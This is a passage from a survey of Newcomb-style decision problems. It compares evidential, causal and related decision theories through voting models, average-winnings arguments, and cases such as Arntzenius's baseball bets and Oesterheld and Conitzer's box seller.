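Weatherson concludes that "CDT" names a family of theories. Its members agree that Up is right if the prediction is causally independent of the choice and Up is better in both columns. Even this description is a little too strict to include Spencer and Wells, who reject causal dominance. An objection to CDT may therefore apply to only some of its versions. Paul's button is a serious problem for a causalist who acts on her first credences, but not for one who minimises expected loss. The envelopes are a problem for the latter.

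The choice of version matters in other disputes too. Adam Elga has argued that CDT cannot both give the intuitive answer to a bet on deterministic laws of nature and recommend two-boxing when those laws serve as the predictor. His proof assumes that the agent has the same credences in both problems. Fusco replies that a causalist who follows Skyrms can reject this assumption, because deliberating about each problem changes the agent's credences.

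### Later selves as voters

EDT seems to go wrong in medical cases such as the smoking lesion, CDT in cases like Egan's, and benchmark theory in others. Briggs argues in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010) that this is not a coincidence. Briggs treats a decision rule as a voting rule whose voters are the agent's possible future selves. Each option corresponds to the self who would have chosen it and would hold the credences appropriate to that choice.

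In the smoking case, for example, Susan has not yet noticed any craving. With the utilities used earlier, her two possible later selves would value her options as follows.

| | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Self who smokes (credence in cancer 0.8) | −7 | −8 |
| Self who abstains (credence in cancer 0.2) | −1 | −2 |

EDT uses only the value each self assigns to her own option. It compares −7 for smoking with −2 for abstaining and recommends abstaining. CDT averages each column, weighting each self's value by Susan's present credence that she will become that self. Smoking comes out ahead by 1 whatever the weights are, so CDT recommends smoking. Benchmark theory takes the value each self assigns to her own option and subtracts the average of her row. The result is 0.5 for smoking and −0.5 for abstaining, so it also recommends smoking.

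EDT therefore goes against both voters, since each would rather smoke. It does the same in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxing self and the two-boxing self both value two-boxing at $1,000 more. This violates what is often called the Pareto condition, or unanimity, which requires a voting rule to rank one option above another if every voter does. Most people would want a voting rule to meet this condition. CDT always meets it, because the weighted average of the voters' values is higher for an option that every voter values more.

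Benchmark theory meets the condition with two options but can violate it with three. Suppose an agent can take $10, take nothing, or accept a gamble. The gamble pays her $80 if an almost perfect predictor expected her to take the $10, and costs her $40 otherwise. If she takes the $10, the average of the three payoffs is $30, so taking the $10 scores −20. If she takes nothing, the average is −$10, so taking nothing scores +10. The gamble scores −30. Benchmark theory therefore recommends taking nothing, although whichever option she chooses, she will afterwards prefer the $10 to nothing. Its defenders could discard taking nothing before calculating the averages, but the theory would then recommend the gamble, which would almost certainly cost her $40.

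CDT has a different weakness, which is that its weights depend on what the agent already expects to do, so she may become a self whose ranking got little weight. For example, CDT tells Paul to press because he thinks he probably won't. One might therefore add a stronger condition: if the self who takes A and the self who takes B both rank A above B, the rule must rank A above B, however the other selves rank them. After all, an agent who is choosing between A and B will become one of those two selves.

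No rule can always meet this stronger condition and still put the options in a consistent order. The following game, which is not Briggs's own proof, illustrates the conflict. An almost perfect predictor sets the prizes behind three doors.

| | Expected red | Expected green | Expected blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open red | $10 | $20 | $0 |
| Open green | $0 | $10 | $20 |
| Open blue | $20 | $0 | $10 |

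The self who opens the red door is almost certain that the first column is the real one, so she ranks blue first, red second and green last. The self who opens green ranks red first, then green, then blue. The self who opens blue ranks green first, then blue, then red. The red and green selves both prefer red to green, the green and blue selves prefer green to blue, and the blue and red selves prefer blue to red. A rule that respected all three agreements would therefore rank the doors in a cycle. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century.

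Under EDT, every door is worth about $10, so the game is a tie. It is also a tie under benchmark theory, and under CDT if the agent starts with equal credences. All three theories violate the stronger condition, because they rank red and green equally even though two selves agree that red is better. Yet a tie seems right here, since each door has the same relation to the other two. That is a reason to think that the condition is too strong and that a good decision theory can violate it.

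In a LessWrong discussion of Briggs's paper, one commenter suggested that voting paradoxes of this kind disappear if voters can report the strength of their preferences as well as the order. Another replied that Briggs's result also covers theories that use such information. The three doors example partly supports both views. The agent knows every dollar amount, and no rule can use those amounts to satisfy all three pairs of selves. But the amounts do give her a principled reason to call the game a tie.

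The conflict arises only when later selves disagree, and Briggs uses the tickle defence to argue that in most decisions they don't. Once Susan has noticed her craving, both of her later selves value the options the same way, and EDT, CDT and benchmark theory all rank the options as those selves do. Newcomb's problem and the door game are unusual because their rules prevent the agent from knowing enough about herself in advance.

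### Whether possible selves can vote

The voters in an election all exist and have to live with the result, whereas here the result determines which voter will exist. If the agent opens the black door, the self who would have opened the white door never exists, so ignoring her cannot be unfair. This removes one of the usual reasons for caring about voting rules, which is that each person's interests deserve some weight.

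Briggs is concerned with cases where the choice changes what the agent believes about the world but not what she desires. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion raised a different worry, that a person who consults future selves might approve of taking a drug because the addicted self would be glad of it. That worry doesn't apply to Briggs's cases because the drug changes the person's desires.

The agent's later selves are easier to defend as a way of describing evidence. A later self is the agent once she knows what she chose, and her opinion counts because it uses that extra information. While the agent is deliberating, each later self is still possible, unlike a self in a branch of a coin toss that she knows did not happen. Unanimity then means that she should take an option if it would look better whatever she learned about her own choice.

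But an evidentialist has no reason to accept unanimity in that form. It closely resembles Pollock's argument about the genetic test, and Ahmed's reply applies again, that a choice that would be right after some news need not be right before it. The way the selves value their options also favours the causalist. The one-boxing self is confident that the opaque box is full, and she values two-boxing at about $901,000 because she keeps that confidence while she imagines taking both boxes. CDT holds the credence fixed in this way, but EDT does not. The voting model therefore can't show that EDT is wrong about Newcomb's problem. It is more useful to causalists, who accept this way of valuing options and still have to decide which later self's credences to use.

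## The argument from one-boxers' higher average winnings

The voting model assumed a causalist way of valuing options. Evidentialists have an argument that seems to assume much less, because it only counts money. It develops the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?", and Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call it the best-known argument for EDT. Weatherson sets out their version, which runs roughly as follows:

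1. On average, one-boxers in Newcomb's problem win more than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT tells everyone who faces the problem to take the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational, since everyone knows in advance that it does better on average.

### From average returns to a rational choice

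The claim about averages is hard to dispute. If R is 0.9, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. As Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, this follows from the description of the problem, so no experiment is needed to check it. A two-boxer could still leave with $1,001,000, but over many games the two-boxers' average will almost certainly be near $101,000.

Participants can also see this in advance, because they know R and can calculate both averages before they choose. This matters because success that nobody could have foreseen is little evidence that a choice was wise. For example, a lottery winner may still have been foolish to buy the ticket.

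The claim that one-boxing "does better" blurs the distinction that Bamberger drew in his letter to Gardner's column. One-boxers win more than two-boxers as a group, but each one-boxer would have won another $1,000 by taking both boxes. CDT recommends the worse option only when we compare the groups, and a causalist thinks that only the payoffs open to the individual are relevant to her choice. In a blog post on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz says that Ahmed agrees that two-boxing is better given what is already in the box, but thinks that this "looks beside the point".

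To conclude that one-boxing is rational, an evidentialist also needs a principle that connects returns with rationality, most obviously that an agent should choose the option with the highest expected return. Wells objects that this principle assumes what the argument was supposed to prove, because the expected return used here is the same quantity as EDT's expected utility. Weatherson rejects the step from returns to rationality because EDT foreseeably earns less than some versions of CDT in certain other problems.

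Wells thinks evidentialists would do better to present the argument as an inference to the best explanation, on which one-boxers are richer because they choose rationally. Wells tests this explanation with a problem called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the participant appears to have blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue becomes far richer, but only because the observer favors blue eyes. Blue gives up $1,000 a month by leaving the second box. Wells argues that if Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers are likewise rich because they tend to have the property that the predictor rewards.

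However, EDT does not recommend Blue's behaviour. Blue knows the colour of her own eyes, so taking one box gives her no further evidence about the million, whereas a participant in Newcomb's problem doesn't know what the scan found, and her choice is evidence about it. An evidentialist can therefore rely on average winnings in Newcomb's problem but not in Bluecomb. But this requires a rule about when to rely on them, so the argument no longer depends on average winnings alone.

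Causalists need such a rule too, unless they are willing to say that winnings never reflect good decisions. In an example from Wells, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, and a participant can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, while those who pay lose $2,000. The richer group chose better, because both groups found the cheque equally often. In Newcomb's problem, however, one-boxers find the million more often than two-boxers do.

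### Riches reserved for the irrational

Lewis replied similarly to the taunt, writing that two-boxers are not rich because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that if an excellent predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis preferred "pre-rewarded", because the million is in place before the choice and the choice does not cause it to be there.

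Lewis hoped that one-boxers, too, would have to accept that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich, whatever rationality is. To his regret, he found that a follower of EDT can consistently deny this.

He imagined that the predictor changes sides and announces a new policy. From now on, it will leave the million only for people it expects to make the choice that EDT rejects. But no choice can fit that description:

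- If EDT rejects one-boxing, the predictor fills the box for expected one-boxers. One-boxing is then strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it.
- If EDT rejects two-boxing, the predictor fills the box for expected two-boxers. Two-boxing is then strong evidence of a million and a thousand, so EDT recommends it.
- If EDT is indifferent, the predictor never leaves a million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so EDT is not indifferent.

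Some people suggested to Lewis that the new problem is possible after all, because a follower of EDT could be certain that she will take both boxes and therefore certain that there is no million. Lewis answered that someone who is certain of what she will do is no longer deliberating.

So a follower of EDT can miss a large reward of this kind only if it comes as a surprise, whereas two-boxers expect to miss it. This follows from how EDT defines a good choice, since EDT recommends an option as soon as the agent learns that a large enough reward goes with it. An evidentialist may count this in EDT's favour, but a causalist who rejects the definition has no reason to. Lewis called the result a standoff, in which the two sides can go on disagreeing about whether the one-boxers' millions prove anything.

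### Two transparent boxes

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, also used a version of the problem with two transparent boxes. Gallow retells it in *Riches and Rationality*, a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. In an earlier round of their game show, both boxes were transparent, and the left one held either $1 million or nothing. Erica and Chloe each saw an empty left box. A third player, Fred, saw $1 million in his and took only that box, leaving the $1,000 in the other.

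Erica and Chloe agree that Fred was wrong to leave the money, yet he ended up much richer than Erica. Chloe asks why Erica's riches should show that she was rational in the later game if Fred's don't show that he was rational in the earlier one. The question is awkward for an evidentialist because EDT also recommends taking both boxes when the player can see inside them.

Erica gives Ahmed's answer that two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Fred knew that his left box held a million and Erica knew that hers was empty, so their winnings are not comparable. Erica's winnings can be compared with Chloe's because the two had the same evidence about the opaque box. Ahmed also takes "foreseeable" to mean foreseeable from the evidence the agent has when she chooses. Someone who can see that the box is empty cannot foresee getting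 a million from any option, so EDT does not direct her to a foreseeably worse one.

Schwarz agrees that this makes Ahmed's position consistent, but asks why a decision rule should be judged this way. Ahmed's test compares the returns an agent can expect given her evidence, using probabilities conditional on each act. A decision rule passes that test if it gives the same advice as EDT, so EDT is a premise of the argument for it.

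The disagreement is easier to see with 2,000 participants, half of whom take one box, and a predictor that is right about exactly 90% of each group.

| | One-boxers | Their average | Two-boxers | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 900 | $1,000,000 | 100 | $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box empty | 100 | $0 | 900 | $1,000 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | $900,000 | 1,000 | $101,000 |

Ahmed compares the averages in the bottom row, since all 2,000 people had the same evidence when they chose. Schwarz compares people only if everything outside their control was the same, including the contents of the box. That means comparing within each of the two upper rows, where two-boxers are $1,000 ahead. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes the causalist's complaint as one about reference classes. Evidentialists tend to walk into rooms with more money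 in them, but causalists do better than evidentialists who walk into the same kind of room.

A third way to group people is to count everyone who faces transparent boxes as facing the same choice, whatever they see inside. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, values each possible output of the agent's decision procedure and lets predictions of that procedure vary with the output. It recommends leaving the $1,000 even when both boxes are transparent. With this grouping, followers of FDT win far more on average than followers of EDT or CDT. Ahmed's requirement of equal evidence therefore protects EDT from the kind of argument that evidentialists use against CDT.

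Everyday comparisons don't show which grouping is right. Schwarz imagines giving a dinner at which guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests' better meals are obviously no evidence for CDT. Because all the guests can read their menus, the two groups differ in both their evidence and their options, so Ahmed and Schwarz can each explain why the comparison is unfair.

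Ahmed recognises that two-boxers win more than one-boxers among players who face the same box contents. He objects that nobody can justify using that group without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but thinks the same is true of the group Ahmed prefers.

### Whether two-boxers had the opportunity

Lewis's reply depends on the claim that most two-boxers never had an opportunity to win a million. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this the "opportunity defence" and constructs a problem in which it may fail. He adapts Harry Frankfurt's stories in which someone is ready to prevent an agent from acting differently but never has to step in.

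In Ahmed's problem, Jones can press one of two buttons on a machine: O, which pays $1,000, or M, which pays nothing by itself. A man called Black has put a chip in Jones's brain that detects a pattern. This pattern always appears a few seconds before anyone decides to press M, and sometimes appears in people who go on to press O. If the chip detects it, Black reprograms the machine so that either button also pays $1,000,000. Jones knows all this. He presses O, the pattern never appears, and he wins $1,000.

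Pressing M corresponds to taking one box. CDT recommends O because pressing O pays $1,000 more whether or not the chip has detected the pattern. EDT recommends M if Jones thinks the pattern appears in fewer than 99.9% of people who press O.

Black's arrangements make it impossible to press M without winning the million. Ahmed argues that although Jones had an opportunity to press M, he therefore had no opportunity to press M and miss the million. It follows that Jones had an opportunity to win the million, so he can't excuse his poverty by saying he never had the chance.

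A causalist might object that Jones had no opportunity to press M either, since the pattern has to appear first and it never did. Ahmed anticipates this objection. He argues only that people who accept the usual verdict on Frankfurt's stories, that the agent could not have done otherwise, cannot use the opportunity defence here. The argument also relies on every M-presser winning the million. In the standard problem with R = 0.9, a tenth of one-boxers find an empty box, so a participant can take one box and miss the million.

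### Which long run is the fair comparison

In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe doesn't want to deny that rational choice has something to do with making money, but she thinks Erica is comparing the wrong long runs. The million is there nine times out of ten in Erica's long run and one time out of ten in Chloe's, so Erica would have more money in front of her however well either of them chose.

To make the disagreement exact, Chloe defines a quantity called CER, for "Chloe-expected return". For any two options A and B,

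CER(A given B) = Σ P(K | B) × V(A & K).

This is the average return from choosing A over the long run that an agent would expect if she chose B. B determines how often each state occurs, and A determines what the agent gets in that state. With R = 0.9, the four values in Newcomb's problem are as follows.

| | In a one-boxer's long run | In a two-boxer's long run |
|---|---|---|
| Average from taking one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
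| Average from taking both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

For example, CER(two-box given one-box) is 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000. This is what two-boxing would earn on average if the predictor had filled the boxes for someone who takes only one.

The two criteria apply to a choice between A and a single alternative, not-A:

- Erica: A is irrational if CER(not-A given not-A) is greater than CER(A given A).
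- Chloe: A is irrational if CER(not-A given A) is greater than CER(A given A).

Erica compares one-boxers' average winnings in the long run they would face with two-boxers' average winnings in theirs. Two-boxing is irrational by her criterion, because one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000. Chloe compares each choice with how the other option would have done in the same long run. One-boxing is irrational by her criterion, because two-boxing would have averaged $901,000 in the one-boxer's long run, more than the $900,000 from one-boxing. Two-boxing is not irrational, because one-boxing would have averaged $100,000 in the two-boxer's long run, less than the $101,000 from two-boxing.

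Erica finds a serious fault in Chloe's criterion by applying it to the two-door game. Whichever door a player opens, the other would have earned her more in the long run, so both choices count as irrational. Chloe first tries to repair this by evaluating strategies of choosing each option with a certain probability, and then by calculating the winnings of a player the predictor cannot predict. Erica objects that Chloe knows she is predictable.

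In the two-envelope game, this pretence would lose Chloe money. Seven times out of eight, her repaired criterion recommends envelope X, which pays $10 on average. Otherwise it recommends envelope Y, which always pays $20. Her average would then be 7/8 × $10 + 1/8 × $20 = $11.25, while Erica takes Y every time and gets $20. Chloe cannot even claim to have done as well as possible in her own long run, since she would have done better by always taking Y.

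### Wealth and wealth creation

Chloe then gives up looking for a single long run in which to compare the two players. She lets each keep her own, but changes what she measures. She no longer asks how much money a player ends up with, only how much the player's choices added or wasted. The loss from choosing A is

CL(A) = CER(not-A given A) − CER(A given A),

and her final proposal is that A is irrational if its loss is greater than the loss from the alternative. One-boxing has a loss of $901,000 − $900,000 = $1,000. Two-boxing has a loss of $100,000 − $101,000 = −$1,000, which is a gain. This is the rule of least expected loss that Gallow and Barnett defend. It lets a player open either door, and Chloe accepts its uncomfortable advice to take envelope X.

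Chloe supports the proposal by comparing one-boxers to people with large inheritances. Someone who inherits a fortune and invests it badly may still be richer than a good investor who started with little. To judge the investments, we have to compare each person's wealth with what they would have had if they had invested differently. By this standard, a one-boxer has an average of $901,000 available and leaves $1,000 of it behind, while a two-boxer has an average of $101,000 available and takes it all. She concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, regardless of how much they end up with.

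Erica suggests measuring what a choice earns by how much the player's fortune rises, which would credit her with the million. Chloe replies with a version of the game in which the predictor pays any million into the player's bank account the day before the player decides whether to take the $1,000, and the player cannot check the account. Both agree that the two versions are alike in every way that matters, but in the new one Erica's choice leaves her fortune unchanged. A before-and-after measure would therefore give different results for the two versions, so Chloe instead compares what a player has with what she would have had if she had chosen differently.

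Erica still thinks that she ends up so rich in the long run because she gives up the thousands. Chloe points out that the predictor could have made all of its predictions before the first game, in which case the millions were already there before Erica gave up anything. Erica accepts that she did not cause them to be there. But she and Chloe still disagree, because Erica thinks that she can take credit for the millions as long as her choices are evidence of them.

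Their disagreement about credit also appears in *Why one-box?*, an imaginary dialogue on LessWrong. The two-boxer in it grants that one-boxing agents win more, but credits a decision only with the winnings it causes and attributes the rest to the kind of agent the predictor examined. One commenter replaces the million with the life of the participant's daughter. This makes two-boxing feel much worse, but the two-boxer can likewise attribute the daughter's survival to the kind of person her parent was when the predictor looked. Higher stakes don't show which consequences a decision should get credit for. Schwarz adds that everyone agrees that anyone who could still choose what kind of agent to be before the prediction should choose to be a one-boxer.

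### Whether the argument ends in deadlock

According to the philosopher Adam Bales, the argument from average winnings ends in deadlock. He holds that comparing two groups' winnings is a fair test of their decisions only if the groups' circumstances are the same except for the decision itself and whatever it makes a difference to. Causalists take "makes a difference to" to mean "causes". Taking one box does not cause the million to be there, so they think comparing all one-boxers with all two-boxers is unfair. Evidentialists take the phrase to mean "is evidence for", so they think the comparison is fair. The averages therefore count against CDT only for someone who has already rejected the causal meaning, which amounts to rejecting CDT.

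Bales finds the same fault in a quick argument for CDT. Its premises are that a rational agent cares about what her choice makes a difference to, and that making a difference is causing. An evidentialist would reject the second premise.

Schwarz goes further and thinks arguments of this kind always beg the question, whether they favour EDT, CDT or FDT. That seems right about Ahmed and Price's version. Its claims about money are true, but a causalist can accept them all and deny that they bear on her choice. Chloe's final proposal is no more neutral, because it compares what a choice earned with what the alternative would have earned had the contents of the box been the same.

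Schwarz admits that the averages have some intuitive appeal, since the participant seems able to choose which group she joins. He compares this reasoning to noticing that people who fly First Class are rich and buying a ticket in order to become one of them. An evidentialist can answer that a traveller already knows how much money she has, whereas the participant does not know what is in the box. Causalists agree that the cases differ in this way but don't think the difference is a reason for her to give up $1,000.

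## Whether average winnings can rank decision theories

If high average winnings in Newcomb's problem count in favour of EDT, low average winnings in other problems should count against it. Defenders of CDT have therefore looked for problems in which followers of EDT end up poorer. Their opponents have replied with a problem in which followers of CDT seem to lose money.

### Bets on baseball

*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) describes a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, of which the Yankees win 90%. Before each game, Mary must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. Always betting on the Yankees earns an average of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game, and always betting on the Red Sox loses the same amount.

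Just before Mary bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win. A winning bet pays $2 on the Red Sox but only $1 on the Yankees. A losing bet costs her $1 on the Red Sox and $2 on the Yankees. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox after either announcement, and Mary steadily loses money by following this advice. According to Arntzenius, a follower of CDT would ignore the announcements, stay 90% confident of a Yankees win and make a steady profit.

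| | Games with the announcement "you will win" | Games with the announcement "you will lose" | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | 90%, gaining $1 | 10%, losing $2 | $0.70 gain |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | 10%, gaining $2 | 90%, losing $1 | $0.70 loss |

According to Schwarz, Ahmed replies that we should ask what Mary can foresee from the evidence she has when she bets. Among people who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox do better by $1. Before the announcement, Mary would expect to do better by betting on the Yankees, but EDT would also recommend the Yankees then. Wells agrees that there is no single standpoint from which EDT recommends the worse bet.

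The table has the same pattern as Newcomb's problem, but with the sides exchanged. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers do better in each column but one-boxers do better overall, and Ahmed judges by the overall figures. Here he judges by the columns, because Mary knows which column she is in.

Wells also objects to the causalist's side of the comparison. At these odds, CDT recommends betting on the Yankees only if the bettor's credence that they will win is above 2/3. Suppose a causalist expects to bet on the Yankees and the predictor tells her that she will lose. She can infer that the Red Sox will win, so she now prefers to bet on them. But once she expects to do that, the same announcement implies that the Yankees will win. Her position is much like that of the man in Damascus. Arntzenius avoids this problem by assuming, in a footnote, that she has no credences about which bet she will place.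 A causalist who knows how she makes decisions can't count on the profit, so the example doesn't show that CDT earns more.

### Paying not to see a light

Wells offers a different problem, based on the earlier example of a box that holds either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, depending on a fair coin toss. As before, a player can take the box for free or foolishly pay $3,000 for it.

Wells adds a predictor and a light. After the coin toss, the predictor forecasts whether the player will buy the box. It turns the light on if the box contains the cheque and it expects the player to take the box for free. It turns the light off if the box contains the invoice and it expects the player to buy. In the other two cases, it tosses another coin to set the light. The player can look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

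Suppose the predictor is perfect and Eva, an evidentialist, sees the light on. If she buys the box, the predictor expected her to, and the light could then be on only if the box contains the cheque, so she is certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the light is always on when the box contains the cheque and half the time when it contains the invoice, so the probability of the cheque is 2/3. The expected value of taking it for free is therefore 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. The table gives this result and the corresponding figures for the other cases.

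| Expected value under EDT | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Once Eva looks at the light, buying the box seems better whether the light is on or off, but before she looks, buying seems worse. This is possible because people who buy the box see the light on only a quarter of the time, while people who take it for free see it on three quarters of the time. Eva knows that if she looks, she will buy the box and lose an average of $2,000. So she pays $2,000 not to look and takes the box for free, which reduces her average loss to $1,000. A causalist takes the box for free whether the light is on or off, so she has no reason to pay to avoid looking, and she gains an average of $1,000.

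Eva cannot use the two-boxers' usual excuse, because the fair coin gives everyone the same chance of the cheque. An evidentialist might reply that Eva loses only because she cannot commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells answers that the causalist cannot commit either and still does better, so something else must explain the difference.

Ahmed replies, in a 2020 paper that Weatherson discusses, that comparing the two players' winnings is unfair because they start with different evidence about something that affects the value of looking. At the first stage, Eva knows that she will follow EDT later, and the causalist knows that she will follow CDT. Weatherson objects that players' evidence also differs in Newcomb's problem, where a committed two-boxer expects an empty box and a committed one-boxer expects a full one. If such a difference makes a comparison unfair, evidentialists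 lose their original argument as well.

An evidentialist could try to separate the cases by arguing that the players' expectations in Newcomb's problem differ only because of the choice they are now making, whereas Eva's expectation concerns a later choice that she treats as settled. But an evidentialist who argues this way concedes that Eva has good reason to distrust the choice her theory will recommend a few minutes later.

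### A coin and a signal

Weatherson constructs another problem to avoid Ahmed's complaint. Before the game, a predictor forecasts, almost perfectly, what the player would announce after heads and after tails. A fair coin then lands heads or tails, and only the player sees the result. The player announces "Up" or "Down". The predictor hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed, caring only about being right. The player's payoffs, in units of utility, are as follows.

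| | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, player announces Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, player announces Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, player announces Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, player announces Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends Up, which pays at least 40, and the predictor knows this. After tails, the value of each announcement depends on what the predictor expected:

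- If it expected Up after tails as well, hearing "Up" gives it no information, so it guesses at random and the player gets an average of 34. Hearing "Down" surprises it, so it again guesses at random and the player gets an average of 22.
- If it expected Down after tails, hearing "Up" makes it guess heads, wrongly, and the player gets 40. Hearing "Down" makes it guess tails, correctly, and the player gets 44.

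These are the four numbers that divided causalists earlier. EDT recommends Down, and Gallow's version of CDT recommends Up.

A follower of EDT therefore announces Up after heads and Down after tails, which lets the predictor guess correctly every time. The payoffs are 40 and 44, an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's theory always announces Up, so the predictor has to guess at random. The average payoff is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

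Weatherson then replaces the 400 with an unknown payoff, x. The average for Gallow's theory becomes (108 + x) / 4, which is below 42 when x is below 60. But a player can win x only after heads, and the two theories disagree only about what to do after tails. Under both theories, the value of a choice depends only on what can still follow from it, which the economist Peter Hammond calls consequentialism, so x doesn't affect either recommendation after tails. Which theory has the higher average therefore depends on a number that is irrelevant to their disagreement.

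Weatherson concludes that an evidentialist cannot coherently rely on average winnings, not that Gallow's theory is right, since that theory earns less than EDT in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed's complaint about unequal positions does not apply here, because after tails every player has the same beliefs, whatever theory they follow.

Ahmed's requirement of equal evidence still gives evidentialists a reply, however. It becomes visible when the averages are split by how the coin landed.

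| | After heads | After tails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of EDT | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Follower of Gallow's theory | 220 | 34 | 127 |

Among players who have seen tails, followers of EDT do better. The whole advantage of Gallow's theory comes from cases where the coin lands heads. There, both players make the same announcement, but the follower of Gallow's theory earns more because of what she would have done after tails. To say that this is no reason to announce Up once the coin has landed tails, an evidentialist has to hold that winnings count only when we compare people with the same evidence. Schwarz objected that this condition already assumes EDT's way of valuing an act.

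### Selling boxes to causalists

Evidentialists and their allies can also use a newer problem against CDT. In Newcomb's problem, a causalist never pays anything, so she can say that she did the best she could in a bad situation. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a case in which she chooses to play even though she could decline and lose nothing.

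A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to buy. Both know that the prediction is 75% accurate. The buyer has no source of randomness that the seller could not predict.

Whichever box the buyer chooses contains the $3 only if the seller was wrong, which has a probability of 0.25. The seller's expected profit is therefore $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25, and the buyer's expected loss is the same. EDT recommends buying nothing.

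A follower of CDT instead starts with her credences p₀, p₁ and p₂ that the seller expected her to buy nothing, the first box and the second box. Each box contains money unless the seller expected her to buy it, so the probability of money is p₀ + p₂ for the first box and p₀ + p₁ for the second. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of 0.5 or more of containing money. That box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 to her and costs $1, so CDT recommends buying it for an expected gain of at least $0.50. Once she has paid, she learns what she chose and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

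Some of the more elaborate causal theories have the same problem. Benchmark theory, for example, values buying a box at −0.83 or more and buying nothing at about −1.08, so it also recommends buying. Buying nothing gets the lower value because the seller would probably have foreseen it and filled both boxes.

A causalist might object that the loss is only an expected loss and the two sides disagree about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier stage that produces a certain loss. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers not to come back with the boxes on Tuesday if the buyer pays her $0.20. The buyer knows she will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box, with an expected loss of $0.25. So she pays $0.20, although she could have kept all her money by refusing both offers. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of deals that guarantees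 a loss.

The Monday offer resembles Wells's problem, with the two theories' roles swapped. In both, a player pays to avoid a choice that her own theory would later recommend. An evidentialist who accepts Ahmed's reply to Wells should let causalists use it here too, because a buyer who expects to follow CDT on Tuesday has different evidence from one who expects to follow EDT. The reply does not help with the original offer, which has only one stage.

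### Replies for the causalist

The seller does not need to be very accurate to exploit a causalist, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict a real one well enough. Suppose the seller predicts correctly only 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in a box instead of $3. The buyer still thinks that one of the boxes is worth at least $1.05, and the seller still expects a profit of $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or about five cents. People are often this predictable even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it had lost, out of about 2.2 million. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, a seller who had its code could predict it perfectly.

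Tossing a coin would protect the buyer if the seller could not foresee the result. But under CDT, tossing a coin is at best as good as choosing the box that looks better, so some followers of CDT would never toss one. The seller could also discourage tossing by emptying both boxes whenever she saw the buyer reach for a coin.

Some causalists may say that CDT was never meant for such cases, so testing it on them is unfair. This defence is awkward because CDT's best-known distinctive recommendation concerns Newcomb's problem, which also has a predictor and boxes filled in advance.

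Others may accept the loss and argue that a theory can reasonably give different advice at different times. In Newcomb's problem, for example, CDT recommends paying to commit to one box before the prediction and taking both boxes after it. Few people count this against CDT, because the agent can influence the contents of the box only before the prediction. EDT's advice changes similarly when a participant sees into transparent boxes. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that no such event happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller has already made her prediction and the buyer learns nothing new about the boxes, so the only change is that the buyer now faces a choice that was previously in the future.

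The most promising reply is to change CDT. The buyer has no good basis for a single set of credences, so the modified theory could let her have several at once and value each option by the set that gives it the lowest expected utility. For each box, at least one set implies that the box is probably empty, so she buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, she would still take both boxes, since this pays $1,000 more on any credences. However, the modified theory gives up the rule of maximising expected utility with one set of credences. Requiring a ratifiable option would be a worse change, because the buyer has none. If she had settled on either box, she would prefer the other, and if she had decided to buy nothing, she would expect both boxes to be full.

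### Measures that favour one side

No theory can earn the most in every possible problem, because someone could always design a problem that rewards people for following a different theory. Ranking theories by their winnings therefore requires a measure that specifies which problems count and which players to compare. Oesterheld has argued that choosing such a measure is about as hard as choosing a decision theory.

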